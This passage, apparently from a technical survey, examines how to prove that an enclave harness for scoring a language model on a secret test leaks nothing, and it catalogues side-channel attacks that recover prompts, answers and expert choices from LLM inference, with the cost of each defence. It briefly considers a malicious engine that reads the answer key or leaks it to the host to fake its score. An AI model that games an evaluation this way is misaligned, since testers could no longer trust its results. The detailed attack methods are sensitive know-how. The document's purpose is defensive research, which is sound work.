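- It writes only to `r` and to its own working memory.
- It sends nothing out of the enclave.
- It does not read the answer key.

An engine that broke the second rule could change `i` in one run but not the other. The last rule isn't needed for secrecy, but without it an engine could read the key and score 1,000 without running the model. The contract doesn't require the answers to be correct.

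### Four faulty harnesses

Four faults in the harness show how much the methods differ:

- **Overrun:** the harness copies the encrypted score to the host's memory, but takes the length from a variable that the host controls.
- **Signal:** it tells the host "still working" only if k₁ is B.
- **Misdelivery:** it encrypts question 1 and sends it to the developer.
- **Substitution:** it releases a number from 0 to 3 that encodes k₁, in place of the score.

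| Method | Overrun | Signal | Misdelivery | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moat | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked only if the protocol model treats the developer as an attacker | Allowed |
| /CONFIDENTIAL | Blocked | Allowed, if the message goes through `send` | Allowed | Allowed |
| PoBF framework | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Full specification, as in Ironclad | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
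| Verdeca with the history policy | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Moat allows the substitution because its policy, like the gate policy, does not restrict how the program computes the released value. The PoBF framework allows the misdelivery because it has only one "secret" tag. The entry for Ironclad assumes that the specification describes every message the harness may send.

The two methods that block all four faults need the most manual work, but the harness is only a few lines long. The inference engine is the difficult part, and none of these five projects verified one. A reasonable plan would be to prove the harness with a relational logic or a full specification, and to use automatic checks like those of /CONFIDENTIAL to keep the engine within its contract. The original checks stop an application from reading the library's memory, but they would not stop the engine from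 reading the answer key or changing `total`. They would need to be stricter, and the harness's data would need the same kind of barrier as the library's encryption keys.

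## How does a proof cover memory addresses and timing?

The host can observe which memory an enclave uses, but most of the proofs so far assume that it sees only messages and the contents of memory outside the enclave. *SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to observe a confidential virtual machine's memory use. A malicious hypervisor can block access to a page of memory and detect when the enclave tries to use it, which locates the access to within 4 kilobytes. It can also fill the shared processor cache with its own data and use timing to find which parts the enclave displaces, which locates the access to within 64 bytes. Intel, AMD and Arm exclude both channels from the protections they promise for their hardware, so the program has to deal with them.

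Zhang and colleagues ran untrusted code inside a confidential virtual machine and had it signal to a colluding hypervisor through its memory use, at 497 kilobits per second or more. At that rate, a malicious inference engine that sent no messages could still leak the 2,000-bit answer key in about four milliseconds and a 128-billion-bit model in about three days.

### Adding the trace to the view

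The definition of noninterference allows the observer's view to contain anything, so it extends easily to these channels. The view now includes the leakage trace, a list to which the program adds an entry at each step that the observer might detect. Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala (2025), in *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers*, use three kinds of entry:

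- the address of each memory read;
- the address of each memory write;
- the outcome of each conditional jump.

The values that the program reads and writes are not in the trace. Some instructions, such as division, can take longer for some operands than for others, and Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues (2016), in *Verifying Constant-Time Implementations*, allow a fourth kind of entry that records the size of those operands. A program is constant-time if:

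for all s₁ and s₂: if s₁ ~ s₂, then trace(s₁) = trace(s₂)

For a host that knows neither secret, s₁ ~ s₂ means only that s₁ and s₂ have the same public facts. The trace records exact addresses, although the host usually sees only pages or cache lines. Recording exact addresses simplifies the proof, which then doesn't have to model the cache. As long as the cache reacts only to addresses, equal traces produce the same cache behaviour.

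The original harness fails this test because it branches on whether `r = kᵢ`. The branch-free version needed for Verdeca avoids this.

Branching on a secret is harmless if the observer learns the secret anyway. Suppose the parties publish the score, and the harness then skips printing a certificate if the score is below 500. Almeida and colleagues allow this by requiring equal traces only for runs whose public outputs also agree. *Output-sensitive Information flow analysis* (2019) calls programs that meet this condition output-sensitive constant-time. Delimited release makes the same kind of exception. The exception does not apply if the host should not learn the score.

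The name "constant-time" is misleading because, as Conoly and colleagues point out, the property concerns the flow of data, not measured time. A constant-time program can take longer when its public input is longer or the host interrupts it. Conversely, a program that reads from a secret-dependent address and then waits until a fixed moment to answer always takes the same time, but the address still reveals the secret.

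In data-oblivious code, only data accesses have to be independent of secrets. The code may branch on a secret if both branches access the same data, even if one takes longer. The host may still be able to tell which branch ran by watching the processor fetch instructions from memory.

### Looking up one token

An inference engine starts by converting each token into a row of numbers from an embedding table. Take a table with 128,256 rows, the vocabulary size that Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, give for a Llama 3.2 model. If each row holds 4,096 two-byte numbers, it takes up 8,192 bytes, and the row for token t starts at:

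address = start of table + 8,192 × t

A direct lookup, `row := E[t]`, puts the row's address in the trace, and the host can compute t from it. Even a host that sees only which pages are accessed can recover t if the table starts at a page boundary, because each row then fills exactly two pages and shares neither with another row. By following the lookups, the host can read the whole question. It can also read the model's answer, because the engine looks up each token it generates in the same table.

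The engine can hide t by reading every row and selecting one arithmetically:

```
row := 0
for j = 0 to 128255
    m := mask(j, t)
    for c = 0 to 4095
        row[c] := row[c] or (E[j][c] and m)
```

Here `mask(j, t)` is all 1-bits if j = t and all 0-bits otherwise, so `and m` keeps row t and turns every other row into zeros. The program must also compute the mask without branching, and Almeida and colleagues show how to do this with bit operations. Their method computes x = `j xor t`, which is 0 only if j = t. The top bit of `(not x) and (x − 1)` is 1 if x is 0 and 0 otherwise, and the program copies that bit into every position of the mask.

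Both loops have public limits, so j and c take the same values in the same order in any two runs. Every address depends only on j, c and the position of the tables in memory. The secret t affects only the data values, so the traces are equal.

Scanning for one token reads 128,256 × 8,192 = 1,050,673,152 bytes, or about 1.05 GB, while a direct lookup reads 8 kilobytes. At 100 GB per second, one scan takes about 10.5 milliseconds. All the tokens in a prompt can share a scan because the engine has them from the start, but each generated token needs its own.

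An 8-billion-parameter model with two bytes per parameter reads nearly 16 GB of weights to generate one token when it serves a single prompt. The scan adds only about 7 per cent to that.

### Hiding the row among random ones

Oblivious RAM, or ORAM, avoids reading the whole table. As Qu, Ateniese and colleagues (2026), in *TENNOR*, explain, it hides each access among additional reads and writes and periodically reshuffles the data, so the host learns only how many accesses there were. One widely used design, Path ORAM, arranges the rows in a binary tree. For this table, the tree could have 2¹⁷ leaves and room for four rows at each node. The program assigns every row to a random leaf and keeps it somewhere on the path from the root to that leaf. A list called the position map records the leaf for each row. To fetch row t, the program:

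1. looks up the leaf for t in the position map;
2. reads every node on the path to that leaf;
3. assigns t to a new random leaf;
4. re-encrypts the rows on the path and writes them back, keeping any that no longer fit in a small overflow area, the stash.

When the program needs row t, the host sees it read a path to a random leaf. The next time the program needs that row, it reads a path to a different random leaf, so the host can't tell that both reads are for the same row. The paths are random, so traces differ even between runs with the same secrets, and the proof has to use probabilistic noninterference.

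A path has 18 nodes with 72 slots in total. Reading and rewriting them moves about 1.18 MB, roughly 890 times less than the scan. The tree takes up 8.6 GB, about eight times as much memory as the table.

In an enclave, however, much of this advantage disappears. Liu, Hicks and Shi's *Memory Trace Oblivious Program Execution* assumes that a controller on the processor chip manages the ORAM, out of the attacker's sight. SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP have no such controller, so ordinary software has to manage the ORAM, and the host can watch that software look up t in the position map. The software therefore has to be data-oblivious too, which is called double obliviousness. It can hide the lookup by scanning the whole position map, which is only about half a megabyte. Rewriting the path is harder because the software must also hide which row goes into which slot. If it scans all 72 slots to fill each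 one, it reads 5,184 rows, or about 42 MB, and the advantage over the full scan falls to a factor of 25 at most. Better algorithms recover part of the lost advantage.

Liu and colleagues call the full scan "trivial ORAM" and recommend it for small amounts of data. They also divide data among several small ORAMs, because each access then takes less work. A program that finds the largest number in a secret list needs no ORAM for the list, because it reads every entry in order.

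Designs for a single task can be much faster. Qu and colleagues train neural networks with hundreds of thousands of outputs inside Intel TDX, using only a small part of the network for each input and hiding which part is used. Their system is 13 to 470 times faster than one that uses Path ORAM, and it cut one training run from 208 hours to about 26 minutes. They claim that the algorithm is oblivious, but don't claim this for the compiled program.

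### Proving that two traces agree

Liu and colleagues extend the label-checking rules to memory traces. Their type checker works out a pattern of memory accesses for each piece of code and applies three additional rules:

- A branch on a secret passes only if both sides have the same pattern.
- A secret may not decide how often a loop runs.
- A secret may select an entry in an array only if the whole array is in one ORAM.

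The harness breaks the first rule, because it reads and writes `total` after a correct answer and does nothing after a wrong one. Liu and colleagues' compiler would add an `else` branch that increments a dummy variable. It would keep `total` and the dummy in one ORAM, so the host could not tell which was being accessed. It would keep the instructions for both branches in another ORAM. Liu and colleagues tried their method on short algorithms such as shortest paths, clustering and matrix multiplication. Their model leaves out timing, caches and branch prediction.

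The tool ct-verif, by Almeida and colleagues, uses self-composition instead. Before every branch and memory access, it inserts a claim that the two runs agree. For the direct lookup, the result is:

```
claim: t = t′
row := E[t]
row′ := E′[t′]
```

The claim is false when t = 0 and t′ = 1, so the tool rejects the lookup. For the scan, the claims are j = j′ and c = c′, and the tool finds the necessary invariants itself. Self-composition is usually slow because the two runs can take different paths. Here, the tool rejects any program whose runs can do so, so both copies can run in step and the solver has no more paths to consider than in the original program. Almeida and colleagues checked in Coq that this method correctly accepts or rejects programs in a small language, but their check doesn't cover the exception for public outputs.

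ct-verif works on LLVM code after the compiler has optimised it. Almeida and colleagues measured program length in lines of Boogie, a verification language whose programs are about as long as the LLVM code. The tool took 44 seconds to check one step of the SHA-512 hash function (20,000 lines), almost eight minutes for the elliptic-curve library curve25519-donna (10,000 lines), and about two minutes for a routine that decrypts internet traffic (20,000 lines). In their experience, ct-verif finds subtle mistakes in code written to be constant-time, but there is little point in running it on other code.

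Jasmin is a programming language for fast cryptography, and EasyCrypt is a proof assistant. *The Last Mile* (2019) translates Jasmin programs into EasyCrypt and adds a variable, `leakages`, that records every branch condition and memory address. The proof must show that `leakages` is the same in any two runs with the same public inputs. EasyCrypt can compute which inputs must be equal to guarantee this, so the user only has to check that those inputs are all public. The method has worked on individual cryptographic routines.

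Binsec/Rel examines the finished executable. It runs the program with symbols in place of the secrets, follows two runs at once, and uses a solver to check whether any branch or memory address could differ between them. The version described in *Binsec/Rel* (2022) accepts x86 and ARM programs. It can find leaks and prove their absence, but only up to a limit on how far it explores. The experiments in *Binsec/Rel* (2019) used fixed lengths for keys and buffers, such as three 256-bit buffers for curve25519-donna. Fixed lengths suit a harness that pads every prompt, but the tool would have to unroll the embedding scan into more than 500 million steps for each token.

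The tool *DALC-CT* (2026) runs a compiled program repeatedly with different secrets and compares the recorded instructions. It detected every faulty program in its test set within a few rounds. Like other tests that compare pairs of runs, it can't prove that a program is safe.

Conoly and colleagues have shown how to avoid comparing runs at all. Instead of proving that two traces are equal, they prove that one function f predicts the trace from public information:

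there is a function f such that, for all s: trace(s) = f(public part of s)

For the scan, f takes the position of the tables and returns the full list of addresses in order. The definition must introduce f before the secret, because if f could depend on the secret, it could return a trace that contained the secret.

Conoly and colleagues' formulation also handles choices that the program leaves open, such as where in memory the compiler puts a temporary buffer. A program may compare two addresses and branch on the result, so its trace depends on those choices. The formulation allows this as long as the compiler doesn't base the choices on secrets. They used Coq to machine-check proofs for several cryptographic routines, down to RISC-V machine code. Their method covers only programs that terminate.

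### When the compiler puts the branch back

A compiler may change anything that does not affect a program's results. In the embedding scan, it might detect that m is zero for every row except t and insert a branch that skips those rows. The program would run faster with the same output, but the host could again see t. Arranz Olmos, Barthe and colleagues mention a real example, reported by Scott, in which the Clang compiler turned code from the cryptography generator Fiat-Crypto into branching code for 64-bit RISC-V processors.

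One remedy is a compiler proved to preserve the constant-time property. In *Formal Verification of a Constant-Time Preserving C Compiler* (2020), Barthe, Blazy and colleagues modified CompCert, a C compiler already proved correct, and proved that the modified version never makes a constant-time program leak. According to Conoly and colleagues, this work covered 17 of the compiler's 20 passes.

The central idea, in the form that Conoly and colleagues give it, is that each pass has a function g that converts the old program's trace into the new one's:

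new trace = g(old trace)

The function g computes the compiled program's trace from the source program's trace, so two runs with equal source traces also have equal compiled traces. A compiler pass may remove, reorder or add memory accesses, as long as g can still compute the new trace from the old one alone. The pass that adds `if j = t` fails because the old trace does not contain t.

The other remedy is to check the compiled code with a tool like Binsec/Rel. The parties then don't have to trust the compiler. This approach also fits well with attestation, because they can check the exact file that the enclave's measurement covers. But they have to repeat the check after every change, and machine code is harder to analyse because it loses much of the source program's structure.

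A compiler can also repair code that isn't constant-time. *FreeSBee* (Ganz, Knothe and colleagues, 2026) modifies the CompCert compiler to replace branches on secrets with code that computes both results and selects one. The paper tests this on an electronic door opener that decrypts messages with AES, a standard cipher. For each block of data, the program called a multiplication function 144 times. The function returned early if a secret input was zero, about once in 256 calls. After the change, the standard deviation of the decryption time fell from 78.8 to 19.3 processor cycles, but the average time increased. In a simple model of the processor, decryption took 200,100 cycles, up from a maximum of 105,600.

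Statistical tests still found signs of a leak, apparently because the function looked up entries in a table. Ganz and colleagues therefore replaced each lookup with a loop that touches every cache line of the table once, much like the embedding scan. The number of cycles the function took still varied, because this processor multiplies some numbers faster than others.

### Below the instruction set

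*Towards Efficient Verification of Constant-Time Cryptographic Implementations* (2024) lists five sources of timing leaks: branches, loops, memory addresses, instructions with variable timing, and hidden features of the processor. It covers only the first three, as do most verification tools.

Speculative execution belongs to the fifth group. To save time, a processor guesses the outcome of a branch and continues before it knows whether the guess was right. Suppose a public list `a` has n entries and the answer key follows it in memory:

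```
if i ≤ n
    x := a[i]
    y := b[x]
```

When i = n + 1, the program should skip both lines. If the processor mispredicts the branch, it reads k₁ as the next list entry and starts loading `b[k₁]`. It later discards x and y, but the data it loaded stays in the cache, where the host can detect it. The ordinary trace records only that the program did not take the branch.

Speculative constant-time also includes in the trace the steps that the processor takes after wrong guesses. The traces must agree for every possible sequence of guesses, because the attacker may be able to influence the guesses. *(Dis)Proving Spectre Security with Speculation-Passing Style* (2025) shows how to check this with existing tools. Its method rewrites the program so that speculation becomes part of its ordinary behaviour, then adds a variable that records every branch and address. The original program is speculatively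 constant-time if and only if the new one satisfies ordinary noninterference.

Compilers need a separate proof that they preserve the stronger property of speculative constant-time. Arranz Olmos, Barthe and colleagues (2025), in *Preservation of Speculative Constant-Time by Compilation*, provide one in Coq for a small compiler with some of the critical passes of the Jasmin compiler. They also corrected Jasmin's type checker for speculative leaks and found that all the existing cryptographic code in Jasmin needed only minor changes to pass the corrected checker.

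Some processors also have prefetchers that react to data. If a value in memory looks like an address, the prefetcher loads whatever is stored there. This breaks the assumption that cache contents depend only on the addresses a program uses. In 2024, an attack named GoFetch used such a prefetcher in Apple processors to extract keys from constant-time code.

Arithmetic is a particular concern for language models because floating-point operations can be much slower when they involve subnormal numbers, which are extremely close to zero. A developer who also runs the host could choose weights that produce such numbers only for certain questions, and then time the engine. Setting the processor to treat subnormal numbers as zero removes the best-known cause of this timing variation, but changes the results very slightly. Almeida and colleagues cite work by Andrysco and colleagues showing that floating-point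 timing had already led to serious vulnerabilities outside cryptography. Andrysco and colleagues also wrote a library that does the arithmetic with integers instead, and ct-verif verified its functions.

Intel and Arm offer modes in which certain instructions take the same time whatever their operands are. These modes mainly cover integer and logical instructions, so they help cryptography more than inference. A proof that relies on such a mode also has to show that the mode is on whenever the program handles secrets.

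A hardware–software contract states exactly what each instruction may leak. It divides the work into two claims, where contract(s) is the trace that the contract prescribes and hardware(s) is what an attacker can observe on the real processor:

- Program: if s₁ ~ s₂, then contract(s₁) = contract(s₂).
- Processor: if contract(s₁) = contract(s₂), then hardware(s₁) = hardware(s₂).

Together, the two claims imply that the attacker learns nothing about the secrets. A programmer can prove the first without knowing how the processor works internally, and a processor designer can prove the second without knowing the program.

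*Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* (2025) generates such contracts automatically from a list of possible leaks. An earlier tool, LeaVe, checks a given contract against a processor's design. Both need the full design, which Intel and AMD do not publish. For closed processors, tools such as Revizor can test a contract and may find violations, but they can't prove there are none. The second claim therefore remains an assumption for the processors in current enclaves.

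### Hiding when the work ends

The host can always see when a message leaves the enclave. If the engine stops generating as soon as an answer is complete, the time until the next message reveals roughly how long the answer was. A fixed schedule prevents this. The parties agree on a time slot for each question, long enough for the longest permitted answer. The harness starts each question and sends each message at a fixed point in the schedule, and it pads all messages to the same length. If the longest answer takes two seconds, 1,000 questions take 2,000 seconds, even if most answers need only half a second.

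The harness should fill the remaining time with dummy work that looks like real inference. If it just waits for the next slot, the host can tell from the memory accesses when the waiting began. Waiting also requires a clock that the host can't change. If the host makes the clock run fast, the slot will seem to end before the engine has finished, and the harness will send its message as soon as the engine finishes, revealing when the work ended. Doing a fixed amount of work for each question avoids both problems. It also makes the proof easier, since the trace has the same length in every run.

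Random delays add less overhead but give a weaker guarantee. Zhang and colleagues describe work by Ratliff and Vadhan, who add such delays to a program's running time to achieve differential privacy. As with noisy scores, the protection weakens if the host can repeat the run.

### Channels outside the trace

Even a constant-time program can leak through channels that the usual trace omits. For example, the constant-time version of the harness adds a 1 or a 0 to `total` after every question. The addresses it accesses are always the same, but on current AMD SEV-SNP systems the host can read the encrypted memory. The processor encrypts each 16-byte block separately and, as Zhang and colleagues explain, the same content at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. If nothing else in the block changes, its ciphertext changes after a correct answer and stays the same after a wrong one.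 A host that sees each new value reach memory can therefore learn which questions the model got right.

A proof can cover this channel by also recording in the trace which writes leave a block's content unchanged or return it to an earlier value. The harness would then fail, but it could pass by storing a fresh random number in the same block at every step, so that the content practically never repeats. Zhang and colleagues found that even an ORAM with constant-time code leaked through this channel on SEV-SNP. Intel TDX does not let the host read the encrypted memory, and AMD plans to hide it on its Zen 5 processors. On SEV-SNP, the host may also be able to read performance counters, which record events such as cache misses and wrongly guessed branches.

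Power consumption and electromagnetic emissions depend on the data as well as the addresses. Alhalawani and colleagues held a probe next to a Raspberry Pi running a small Llama model and identified, with 97.2 per cent accuracy, which of 50 words it was generating. Their attack targets the multiplication that computes the logits, which reads the whole table of weights for every token, so making the code constant-time would not stop it. The result comes from a small device, so it doesn't show that the attack would work on a server, but a host that owns the server can get close enough to try.

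## Where does language-model inference leak, and what does closing the leaks cost?

Every question in the 1,000-question test passes through the inference engine, so a constant-time proof would have to cover the engine as well as the harness. Most of the engine's work already takes the same branches and accesses the same memory addresses in every run. The leaks come mainly from the code that turns text into numbers and back, and from optimisations that skip work.

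### Why the arithmetic is regular

A dense layer multiplies a list of n numbers, x, by a table of weights, W, with m rows and n columns:

```
for a = 1 to m
    y[a] := 0
    for b = 1 to n
        y[a] := y[a] + W[a][b] × x[b]
```

The loop limits m and n are part of the model's shape, which is public in the test. The address of W[a][b] depends only on a and b, so the program reads every weight in the same order regardless of the weights' values or the question. A GPU divides the loops among many threads, but it can do so using the shape alone. Attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones, also consists mostly of matrix products. Their size depends on the number of tokens, which the harness can hide by padding.

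The regularity disappears if a programmer makes the kernel skip zeros in x, because the kernel then branches on a secret. Enclave researchers have long known about this kind of leak. In 2016, Ohrimenko and colleagues rewrote several machine-learning methods for SGX, including neural networks, so that their memory accesses did not depend on the data. In 2018, the Privado system removed input-dependent accesses from neural-network inference in enclaves. Text is a further problem for language models.

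### What the tokenizer gives away

Most current language models split text into tokens by byte-pair encoding:

1. The tokenizer splits the text into words and each word into single characters.
2. It looks up each pair of neighbours in a merge table, which gives a rank to every pair that it may join.
3. It joins the pair with the lowest rank and returns to step 2, until the table contains none of the remaining pairs.

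*OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces how a tokenizer leaks the string "_BPE", where the underscore stands for a space. The tokenizer first looks up the pairs _+B, B+P and P+E. It joins "_" and "B", a pair with rank 426, and later "P" and "E", a pair with rank 1,687. Because the tables stay in the same place in memory while the program runs, a host that sees which entries the tokenizer reads can repeat the procedure and reconstruct the text without using the weights.

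*TDXRay*, by Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, shows that a host can recover users' prompts from a language model running under Intel TDX. TDX stops the host from editing a confidential virtual machine's page tables directly, but memory-management commands and cache timing still let the host locate memory accesses to within 64 bytes. The virtual machine ran small versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 in the inference program llama.cpp. The host observed the program tokenize each of 500 one-sentence questions once, and a language model then picked out the question from the recovered fragments. The host recovered 287 questions exactly for Llama 3.2 and 316 for Gemma 3. Average similarity to the original, based on the number of character changes needed to match it, was 91.5 and 94.2 per cent respectively. In tests with invented personal profiles, the host recovered complete credit card details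 in 79.2 and 93.6 per cent of cases.

These results assume that the host already knows where each token's entry is in memory. Finding the entries took about six hours for Llama 3.2 and required sending prompts to the program, but the host has to do this only once each time the program starts. A harness that accepts prompts only from the tester would make this harder but not impossible, because each entry keeps the same position within its page from one run to the next. The host also needs the model's vocabulary, which is usually public and which a developer who runs the host knows anyway. Running the model on a GPU would not close this leak, because the tokenizer normally stays on the CPU.

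### Looking up tokens by number

The engine next uses each token's number, t, to select row t of the embedding table. *I Know What You Said* (Gao, Hu et al., 2025) explains that this lookup is a shortcut for a matrix multiplication. Multiplying the table by a list with a 1 in position t and zeros everywhere else gives row t. The full multiplication reads every row, like the scan in the previous section, and is as regular as a dense layer. Ordinary software saves time by reading only row t.

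Gao and colleagues used a program without special privileges to spy on models running on an ordinary computer. They recovered the models' answers with an average edit distance of 5.2 per cent from the originals, and the prompts with 17.3 per cent. Prompts are harder to recover because the engine looks up all their tokens at almost the same time, so the spy program has to guess the order. In *Spill The Beans*, Adiletta and Sunar (2025) recovered 80 to 90 per cent of an API key (a random password for a software service) from a single observation, but at most 40 per cent of the tokens in English text. The key uses few distinct tokens, so they had fewer rows to monitor.

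Both attacks needed memory that the spy shared with the model's program, and an enclave does not share its private memory this way. But the addresses still reveal the text, and TDXRay showed that a host can observe addresses by other means.

The detokenizer converts generated tokens back into text, also using a table. In *Detokenization Leaks*, Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026) observed the detokenizer from another program on the same processor core. Each lookup gave a faint signal, so they sorted tokens into 64 groups, each containing tokens that looked alike in the cache, and trained a language model to turn sequences of groups into sentences. On general conversations, they counted 57 to 87 per cent of full answers as successfully reconstructed, depending on the model, software and computer. With OpenClaw, a popular program for running AI agents locally, they succeeded on 30 per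 cent of opening passages, compared with 62 per cent in the corresponding laboratory test.

A reconstruction counted as a success here if another language model judged that it had the same meaning as the original, and the judge was sometimes lenient. It accepted a sentence in which "Fibromyalgia and Chronic Fatigue Syndrome" had become "Cyanobacteria and fungi". These rates are therefore less informative than TDXRay's counts of exact matches.

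A multiple-choice test doesn't need a detokenizer, because the harness can compare the generated token's ID with the IDs for A, B, C and D. If the model answers immediately with one letter, the engine also never has to look up a generated token in the embedding table. If the model reasons in writing first, the engine still has to look up each token it generates.

### Choosing experts and skipping neurons

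In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router. For each token, the router scores every expert based on the token's internal representation and runs the few with the highest scores. The choice therefore depends on both the weights and the question. DeepSeek-V2 Lite runs 6 of 64 experts in each of 26 layers. There are about 75 million ways to choose 6 from 64, far more than the number of tokens in the vocabulary, so the choices could in principle distinguish every token.

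*MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model's choice of experts varies with the subject of the prompt. Of the model's 1,664 experts, 353 were used significantly more or less often in prompts about the common cold than in prompts about haemophilia. Between prompts about liver cancer and colon cancer, 85 experts differed significantly. An observer can see only how many tokens each expert handles while the engine reads a prompt, but can see which experts handle each token during generation. Ding and colleagues used side channels on ordinary processors and GPUs to infer private details in synthetic health records with 99.8 per cent success and to reconstruct the model's responses with 92.8 per cent success.

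*GATEBLEED* (2025) describes an attack that exploited how Intel's built-in matrix unit saves power to identify which expert had run, with 100% accuracy. This test is much less realistic, because the model had only two experts, one with 24 layers and the other with 16 or fewer, and the signal weakened as the two became more alike. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) covers what an attacker could do with the expert choices, but not how to obtain them through a side channel. It recommends treating a record of the choices as sensitive output.

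An engine can hide which experts the model selects by running every expert and multiplying the unwanted results by zero. For DeepSeek-V2 Lite, this means running 64 experts instead of 6, which takes nearly 11 times as much expert arithmetic. Testing a dense model avoids the problem, but the tester cannot choose the developer's architecture.

Sparse activation saves work within a layer. Some models use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and the software skips the weights that those zeros would multiply. The addresses of the weights it reads reveal which values were not zero.

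On AMD SEV-SNP, the zeros can leak even if the program skips nothing. Yan, Huang and colleagues found in *Relocate-Vote* that a host can learn what an encrypted block of zeros looks like and then search for such blocks in the enclave's memory. They applied this to a 13-billion-parameter ReLU version of Llama 2, asking it for the coordinates of 39,585 places. A simple statistical model using only the pattern of zeros explained 80 per cent of the variation in the places' true coordinates. Earlier researchers had reached 89.6 per cent using the language model's full internal state.

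The attack on the encrypted memory ran on real AMD hardware, but for the language model Yan and colleagues simulated what the host would see, so the 80 per cent figure doesn't account for errors a host would make in practice. AMD's method of hiding the encrypted memory requires a fifth-generation server processor and memory with an optional feature, and the owner must turn the protection on.

### Shortcuts that change the timing

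Serving programs keep a key-value cache of intermediate results for text they have already processed. If two prompts begin with the same words, the program can reuse those results and finish the second prompt sooner. Adiletta and Sunar describe work by Song and colleagues, who reconstructed private prompts from such differences in response time. Any user who can send prompts to the same server could try this.

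Reusing results across test questions would reveal to the host which questions begin alike. The harness can still reuse the results for a public instruction that precedes every question, because that saves the same amount of work in every run. It should process the rest of each question from scratch and group questions into batches of a fixed size, since grouping them by length or subject would make the schedule depend on the test's contents.

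Speculative decoding makes generation faster by letting a cheaper method guess several tokens ahead. The large model checks the guesses together and keeps those it agrees with. Predictable text produces more correct guesses, so the number of tokens accepted at each step depends on both the question and the weights. Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, used these numbers to identify which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. Guessing at random would succeed 2 per cent of the time. The table shows the accuracy for four speculation methods at two temperatures, where a higher temperature means more random choices of words:

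| Method | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| REST | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | 77.6% | 24% |

The observer needed only the sizes of encrypted network messages, which reveal how many tokens the server sends at a time. Randomness reduces the leak for three of the methods but hardly at all for REST. Wei and colleagues propose padding the messages and sending tokens in larger groups.

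Services that send an answer piece by piece can leak its subject even without speculative decoding. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* reproduces the abstract of the Whisper Leak paper, which describes an attack that identified the topics of conversations with 28 models from message sizes and timing. Padding, grouping tokens and inserting extra messages each reduced the attack's accuracy, but none stopped it completely. The 1,000-question harness avoids this network leak because it sends only one score. The host could still count the model's passes, so the harness should turn off speculative decoding, even though this slows generation.

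Sampling is the step that picks the next token from the model's probabilities. A common method sorts the probabilities and adds them up until the total passes a random threshold. Where it stops depends on both the secret weights and the test data. The engine can instead go through the whole list every time and select the result with masks, which takes little compute for a list of about 128,000 numbers.

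The length of an answer also leaks. Researchers cited by Adiletta and Sunar used response times to infer how many tokens a model had generated, and from that the language it was translating into. Always generating the maximum number of tokens, as the stricter loop rule requires, prevents this leak.

### The leaks by stage

In this table, "both" means the test data and the weights. The entries describe ordinary implementations, before any defence:

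| Stage | Addresses depend on | Timing depends on | Who could observe it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Test data | Test data | Host | Tokenize before encryption, or hide the lookups |
| Embedding lookup | Test data; both for generated tokens | Little, apart from length | Host, if the table is in main memory | Read the whole table |
| Dense layers | Neither | Neither, except where arithmetic is slower for some values | Host, through those exceptions | Use arithmetic with fixed timing |
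| Expert routing | Both | Both | Host, if it can observe the processor or GPU that runs the experts | Run every expert |
| Sparse activation | Both | Both | Host; on SEV-SNP also through encrypted memory | Use every neuron and hide the ciphertext |
| Caching and batching | Test data | Test data | Host and other users of the server | Reuse only public text; fix the batches |
| Speculative decoding | Both | Both | Host; anyone on the network if answers are streamed | Turn it off |
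| Sampling | Both | Both | Host, if it runs on the main processor | Process the whole list |
| Stopping | Both | Both | Host; anyone on the network if answers are streamed | Always generate the maximum |
| Detokenizer | Both | Both, slightly | Host; possibly other programs on the machine | Leave it to the recipient |

The rows marked "both" matter most when the developer is also the host, because the developer can then compare the real test with its own runs on the same weights.

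### Can the host observe the GPU's memory?

If the GPU hides its memory accesses from the host, the engine can keep the embedding table and the experts on the GPU and look them up directly. Lee and colleagues assume that it does, noting that the H100's memory and main cache are in the same package as the processor, and that data travelling between the GPU and the rest of the machine is encrypted. That makes the memory hard to tap from outside, but they did not test whether a host could infer the accesses in some other way.

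The main evidence against the assumption comes from Ding and colleagues, who detected expert choices on a GPU through its performance counters and the cache it uses to translate memory addresses. But their GPU was an RTX A6000, which has no confidential mode, and the observer was another program with access to the same GPU. Their work shows that GPU workloads leave usable traces, but not whether a host can read them on an H100 in confidential mode.

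Data may also be stored somewhere the programmer doesn't expect. Adiletta and Sunar ran their model on a GPU and still saw embedding lookups from the main processor. They suspect that Nvidia's unified memory, which lets the two processors share data, had kept the embedding table in main memory. An engine that relies on hidden GPU memory should therefore check that the table is stored there.

Even if the assumption holds, the host sees when the main processor sends work to the GPU and how much data it transfers. Using regular code on the GPU as well is safer, at least where it adds little overhead. A dense model with a full embedding scan does not need the GPU addresses it uses to be secret.

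### The price of a private tokenizer

Hornetz and colleagues tested a defence that stores the vocabulary in a data-oblivious table. Each lookup took 52.5 to 369 times as long as in an ordinary table, but they call the performance acceptable. Lee and colleagues cite the same figures as evidence that the defence is impractical.

The disagreement is mostly about prompt length. Hornetz and colleagues timed individual lookups, which still took only microseconds, and compared them with the time a model needs to answer a short query. Lee and colleagues want to serve long prompts without delaying the first word of the answer. They count about 15.5 lookups per token for Llama 3.1. If each oblivious lookup takes 5 microseconds, the lookups add up to about 8 milliseconds for a 100-token question, which is too short to notice, and about 9 seconds for a 100,000-word document.

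In the paper's own measurements, a standard tree-based ORAM made the tokenizer 19.3 times slower. The time to the first token of the answer rose by a factor of 3.1 on average and 5.1 at worst. Moving the tokenizer to the GPU made it 632 times slower, because GPUs are inefficient when threads take different branches.

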